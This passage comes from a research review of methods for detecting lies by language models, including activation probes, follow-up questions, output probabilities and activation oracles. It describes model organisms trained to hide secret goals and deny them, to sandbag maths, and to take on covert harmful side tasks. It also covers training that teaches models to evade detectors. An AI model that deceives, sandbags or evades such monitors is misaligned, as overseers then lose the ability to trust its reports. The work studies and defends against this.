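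### Is a model in a role lying?

The low scores in the table are failures only if the flat-earther's answers are lies. Von Klinski and colleagues count a false answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its default assistant role. They chose this definition for safety reasons, because a false answer misinforms the user whatever the model's internal reason for giving it.

Smith and colleagues doubt that such answers are strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to make someone believe something false. An actor says false things on stage without trying to fool the audience. In one common test scenario, a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. When the researchers gave this scenario to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, it wrote stage directions for the agent between the lines of dialogue, which looks more like writing fiction than lying. They raise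 the same doubt about the insider-trading test, since its prompt also assigns the model a character.

They also found that a prompt can apparently change what a model believes. After Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. In the fictional scenarios, by contrast, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always worked. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, its answer was not a lie.

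Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such changes of belief with truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They used false claims that historical figures would have accepted, such as the belief in Darwin's time that an ether carries light. Training Llama-3.3-70B to speak as these figures raised the claims' probe scores by only 0.05, on a scale where the model's average score is 0 for false statements and 1 for true ones. When a user objected that many experts disagreed, the model stood by the claims 14% of the time.

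The same measures did detect a larger change in another kind of model. After training on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, some models become malicious in many other areas too. In a Llama model of this kind, the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended 56% of the false claims in a wider set.

This suggests that a model in a role mostly keeps representing the facts as it did before. In Ghosh's experiment with the scholar of 1500, the persona raised the truth scores of old falsehoods. Sturgeon and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, but it was small. They caution that their probes may partly track how plausible a statement sounds. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that the probes were applied to claims in the user's message, not to claims the model made.

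Even a perfect measurement of a model's beliefs would not show whether it is deceiving on purpose, because actors also say things they believe to be false without trying to deceive anyone. None of these probes measures whether the model is sincerely asserting the claim.

### One probe for each kind of deception

If deception takes many forms, a separate probe for each might work better than a general one. Natarajan and colleagues used Apollo's method but varied the instructions, writing pairs of honest and dishonest prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, concealment, bluffing and forgery. They tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The probe trained with the original instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement had 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797.

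The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers picked each best probe by looking at the test results. To see how much of it was luck, they chose the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, where it came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated new examples of each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the original in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight.

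In a separate analysis of 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 71% of the variation in performance, far more than the choice of facts or layer. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive. But the honest and dishonest training examples differ only in their instructions, so the probes could equally well be detecting traces of the instruction.

When Cooney and colleagues tried the more varied training data on 31 models, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B, so a developer could not assume that training data that helped on one model would help on its successor.

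The worst results on transfer between kinds of deception come from small models. In August 2026 an independent researcher trained probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using Apollo's role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging data. The mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset, but 0.468 on the other datasets, slightly worse than guessing. In all five models, probes trained on role-play tended to rate honest responses as more deceptive than sandbagged ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. One weakness of the test is that the 70-billion-parameter Llama had written all the responses, so the small models were only reading another model's deception.

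*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) reports less extreme results for one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, using a layer nearer the middle. A probe trained on role-play scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars then used labeled sandbagging examples to choose about 14 directions in the activations, and restricted the probe to those directions while still training it only on role-play. Its sandbagging score rose to 0.832. The role-play data therefore contained a signal that transfers, but ordinary training gave more weight to features specific to role-play.

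Someone monitoring for an unknown kind of deception would have no labeled examples for choosing among directions. Yoo and Skapars therefore had a language model describe each direction and pick those that seemed general. This achieved 78% of the possible improvement on one insider-trading dataset but only 25% on sandbagging.

*Rift* (2026) presents a more optimistic case for a shared signal. It describes each model's activations by their similarity to 48 reference texts, so that different models can be compared. A probe trained on Qwen then detected deception in two other model families, Phi-3 and SmolLM2, and also worked when the prompts elicited the deception in a different way. But this transfer does not rule out that the probe learned obedience to the prompt rather than deception, because such a probe could transfer just as well if models represent obedience in similar ways.

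## Can detectors expose a lie that the visible text does not reveal?

In most of the tests described so far, a careful reader of the transcript could also have spotted the deception. A harder case is a lie that leaves no sign in the transcript. Suppose a user asks two models whether they know the user's gender, and both reply that they have no information about it. The first model is telling the truth, but researchers have trained the second to assume that every user is a woman and to deny this when asked.

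Researchers study this case with model organisms, which are models they train to behave badly in order to test detection methods. Because the researchers chose what the model hides, it may seem obvious which replies are lies.

### Does the model believe anything different?

Smith and colleagues argued in 2025 that the denial is not obviously a lie. It may be only a reflex, like the reply of the model trained to say that the sky is green. Treating it as a lie can make a detector look worse than it is, but it can also make one look better, because a probe that only recognises the trained denial would be counted as detecting lies.

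Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. For three of the families, the creators had checked only that the models misbehaved. One of these teams had trained models to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and wrote that the models probably did not think of themselves as sandbagging.

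Labels are also unreliable when researchers pressure an ordinary model into lying. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) treated an answer as a possible lie if it contradicted what the model said without the pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed these cases with all the background information, about 25% of the labels changed. Many of the supposed sycophantic lies were probably random changes in the answer, since adding a hint to a question can change a model's answer in either direction.

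These doubts affect how to interpret results on Liars' Bench, a large test set that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets, all generated by the four models under test, and covers both prompted and trained lying. Detectors that had worked well elsewhere, including Apollo's probe, performed close to chance in many of its settings. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies in a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge. The activations in that dataset do differ between lies and honest responses, but probes trained on other lies did not detect the difference. Some of the poor results may be due to the test itself, because Cooney and colleagues found unreliable labels in one of its settings.

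### Secrets that appear in the reasoning

In June 2026 Cooney and colleagues at AISI released 13 model organisms with better evidence of what the models believe. They trained seven kinds of secret into two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, but left out one combination because the model did not lie consistently. One kind of model gives uncritical praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers. Another fabricates citations on AI safety, and a third deliberately gets maths questions wrong in English but not in other languages.

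To make each model, the researchers wrote a prompt describing the secret and how to deny it, and recorded the original model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small corrections to these responses. The researchers then trained Qwen on the corrected responses without the prompt. The finished models discuss the secret in their chain of thought but deny it in their answers.

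For example, the model that believes its user is a woman reasons that the user is female when asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, and chooses the feminine form *allée*. When asked directly whether the user is male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then answers that it has no information.

The translation is good evidence of a belief because the model uses the secret in a task unrelated to denying it. On unfamiliar tasks like this, the gender models acted on the trained belief 60% of the time in the older Qwen version and 78% in the newer one. A comparable model from Liars' Bench did so 49% of the time. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions. The researchers also discarded every response whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

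They also designed a new version of the probe that reads a model's reply to "did you lie in the last message?" To make the training data, they told a model to answer honestly, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. They then asked it which country a famous city is in, followed by the question about lying. An honest model and a liar that doubles down both answer no to that second question, so the probe has to distinguish them by something other than the answer.

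Cooney and colleagues compared this probe with Apollo's and with two detectors that don't use activations. One was a classifier based on how strongly the model leans towards yes or no on 50 unrelated questions. The other was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the transcript, including the reasoning but not the original instructions. They first tested all four on prompted lies from 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Each detector worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71.

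On the trained liars, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 for Apollo's probe, from 0.85 to 0.50 for the unrelated questions, and from 0.81 to 0.65 for the new probe. The judge scored 0.82.

But the test favoured the judge, which read the models' reasoning. The researchers had kept only lies where this reasoning showed what the model believed. The models were also not told to keep incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning. So we can infer little from the judge's score about how well it would catch lies from models that hide their reasoning or do not write any.

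To find out whether the type of secret or the training caused the drop, the researchers gave the original Qwen models the gender secret as an instruction. The new probe's balanced accuracy returned to 0.85, while Apollo's probe stayed near chance. Apollo's probe seems unsuited to this kind of lie, while the new probe seems able to detect it until training changes the model.

### More data and a wider probe

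Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues ranked lies far more accurately on seven of the same models. They trained their probes on FIBS, a dataset of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. About three quarters of the transcripts consist of an existing conversation and a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" Both the first answer and the reply to the follow-up can be honest or deceptive, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "yes" is the honest reply.

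Anyone can check the lies in this dataset against the transcript or common knowledge. The researchers wanted to know whether a probe trained on these lies would also detect a model denying that it has a secret goal.

Their most flexible probe, called *axial*, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and from every token in the last exchange. The researchers add the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two versions, so anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out.

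Each model answered questions about its own secret goal and about goals it did not have. It denied having any of them, so only its denial of its own goal was a lie. With the reasoning removed, the axial probe had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model.

The lies and the honest denials in this test concern different topics, and a probe might score some topics higher than others. Another test therefore compared two models that deny the same goal, where only one of them has it. The AUROC was 0.995, and the probe caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials. At least for this goal, the activations reveal a lie that the text does not.

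### Why the June and October results differ

On the seven shared secrets, the axial probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the June follow-up probe. For this comparison they left the reasoning in the transcript, and these models state the secret in their reasoning. The 0.94 therefore doesn't measure how well the probe detects lies that a model never spells out.

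Reading more layers and tokens accounts for at least 0.09 of the 0.19 difference in AUROC, and possibly all of it. When the researchers trained simple probes on the same data but used only one layer and one token, the median AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The researchers did not separate the effects of the training data, the questions and the other differences. On the maths model, the axial probe did slightly worse than the June probe.

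The two papers also differ in their headline measure, which is balanced accuracy at a threshold fixed in advance in the June paper and AUROC in the October paper. When the threshold was set to flag at most 2% of honest denials, the axial probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies in the October test without reasoning. That corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.69, slightly above the June probe's 0.65.

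The comparison is rough because the questions differ. If anything, it favours the newer probe, because Hollinsworth and colleagues set a separate threshold for each model using honest answers from the test itself, while Cooney and colleagues set theirs using ordinary requests.

A similar gap appears in *AgentDecept* (2026), a study of AI agents that falsify their reports under pressure. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false positive rate and only 18.9% at 1%.

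### Asking the model instead

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. After asking "Did you respond truthfully?", they compared the probabilities that the model gave to "No" and "Yes" as its next word. A model that would answer yes may still give "No" a little more probability after a lie than after an honest answer. The score is

log p(No) − log p(Yes).

Using the model's own output probabilities requires no probe or training data, and it worked about as well as the axial probe. Its median AUROC across the eight models was 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe, and it caught 39% of the lies at the 2% threshold. On the model that believes its user is a woman, it scored 0.97, compared with 0.81 for the probe. The probe can detect these lies, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer it to the output probabilities.

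The probes did outperform the model's own probabilities on lies that no researcher had trained into the model. Models developed in China sometimes give false answers to politically sensitive questions. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, every probe separated these answers from truthful ones with an AUROC of 0.98 or more, while the model's own probabilities scored between 0.70 and 0.96 across the Qwen models. But the test included only answers that a judge rated clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, which excluded more than 80% of them. A probe in real use would also have to classify the ambiguous ones.

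Hopkins and colleagues found that a large model, Qwen3-235B, could judge lies well without special training. When prompted to do so, it had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on their data. Models did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked about themselves, which suggests that they relied partly on ordinary reading of the transcript. Reading the transcript would not help to tell a false denial from a true one with identical wording.

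Fine-tuning a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, to answer the question raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in its training data. On new kinds it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than prompting alone. Detectors trained on other lies almost never detected sandbagging.

### A goal that only some users meet

Seven of the eight models in the October test are meant to have a secret in every conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth to have one only when a line in its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer. For these customers, it recommends renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional company, and denies that it aims to promote the company. For users on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. In tests, it recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 conversations about chips with enterprise customers and in none of the 159 with free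 users.

At a 2% false positive rate, the axial probe flagged 94% of the enterprise denials but only 2% of the free-tier denials. The researchers suggest that the free-tier persona does not believe it has the goal, so its denial is true. If they are right, the probe worked correctly, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would still have missed the goal.

The free-tier denials scored somewhat higher than honest answers about other goals, with an AUROC of 0.745. The gap could be a weak sign of the enterprise goal or just reflect the difference in topic.

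Hollinsworth and colleagues give a similar explanation for their probe's failure on the maths model. When they put an example of the model getting a maths question wrong earlier in the conversation, the AUROC for its later denials rose from 0.63 to 0.93. They argue that without the example the model may not believe it is underperforming. But the example also adds evidence against the denial to the transcript, which makes the lie more like those in the probe's training data. The probe may have depended on that evidence even if the example didn't change what the model believed.

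Researchers risk circular reasoning if they treat a detector's failure to flag a denial as a sign that the model was sincere, because they can then explain away any missed lie. They need independent evidence of what the model believed, and in this case they had some.

### Turning activations into words

That evidence came from an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations without seeing its text. Hollinsworth and colleagues gave it the activations from each denial and asked whether the assistant had responded truthfully. Across all eight models, the oracle had a median AUROC of 0.94 and caught 43% of the lies at the 2% threshold. It also did worst on the maths model, with an AUROC of 0.80. It takes far more compute to run than a probe. Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in May 2026, also translate activations into text,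 so an investigator can read a description instead of a single score. That description is still only evidence about a belief, and Cooney and colleagues caution that reliable, general evidence is hard to get from a model's internals.

### Monitoring agents and training models

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on agents secretly instructed to carry out a harmful side task while doing a user's job. The probes' best AUROCs in two test environments were 0.987 and 0.980, slightly above the 0.977 and 0.976 of the strongest text monitors, which saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In November 2026, FAR.AI followed this with *SynthDeception*, a synthetic dataset for training and testing such probes on realistic agent tasks from many fields.

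Developers could also use a lie detector while they train a model. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) used a probe to send suspicious responses to a reliable but expensive reviewer, while a cheaper reviewer, which lies could fool, rated the rest. With the probe set to catch 99% of the deceptive responses in the training data, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% in one with 405 billion. If the probe had still caught 99% of lies, both rates would have been far lower, so the trained models' lies must have been harder for it to detect. Cundy and Gleave had warned in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that training against a detector can produce evasion instead of honesty. The method also depended on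 training the probe on the same kind of data it would later check. At a threshold that caught 90% of lies, a probe trained this way flagged 1.9% of honest responses from a Qwen model, but probes trained on other datasets flagged between 43% and 67%, too many for the expensive reviewer to check. The lies in this experiment were always visible in the conversation, so a monitor that read the text would have done better than the probe.
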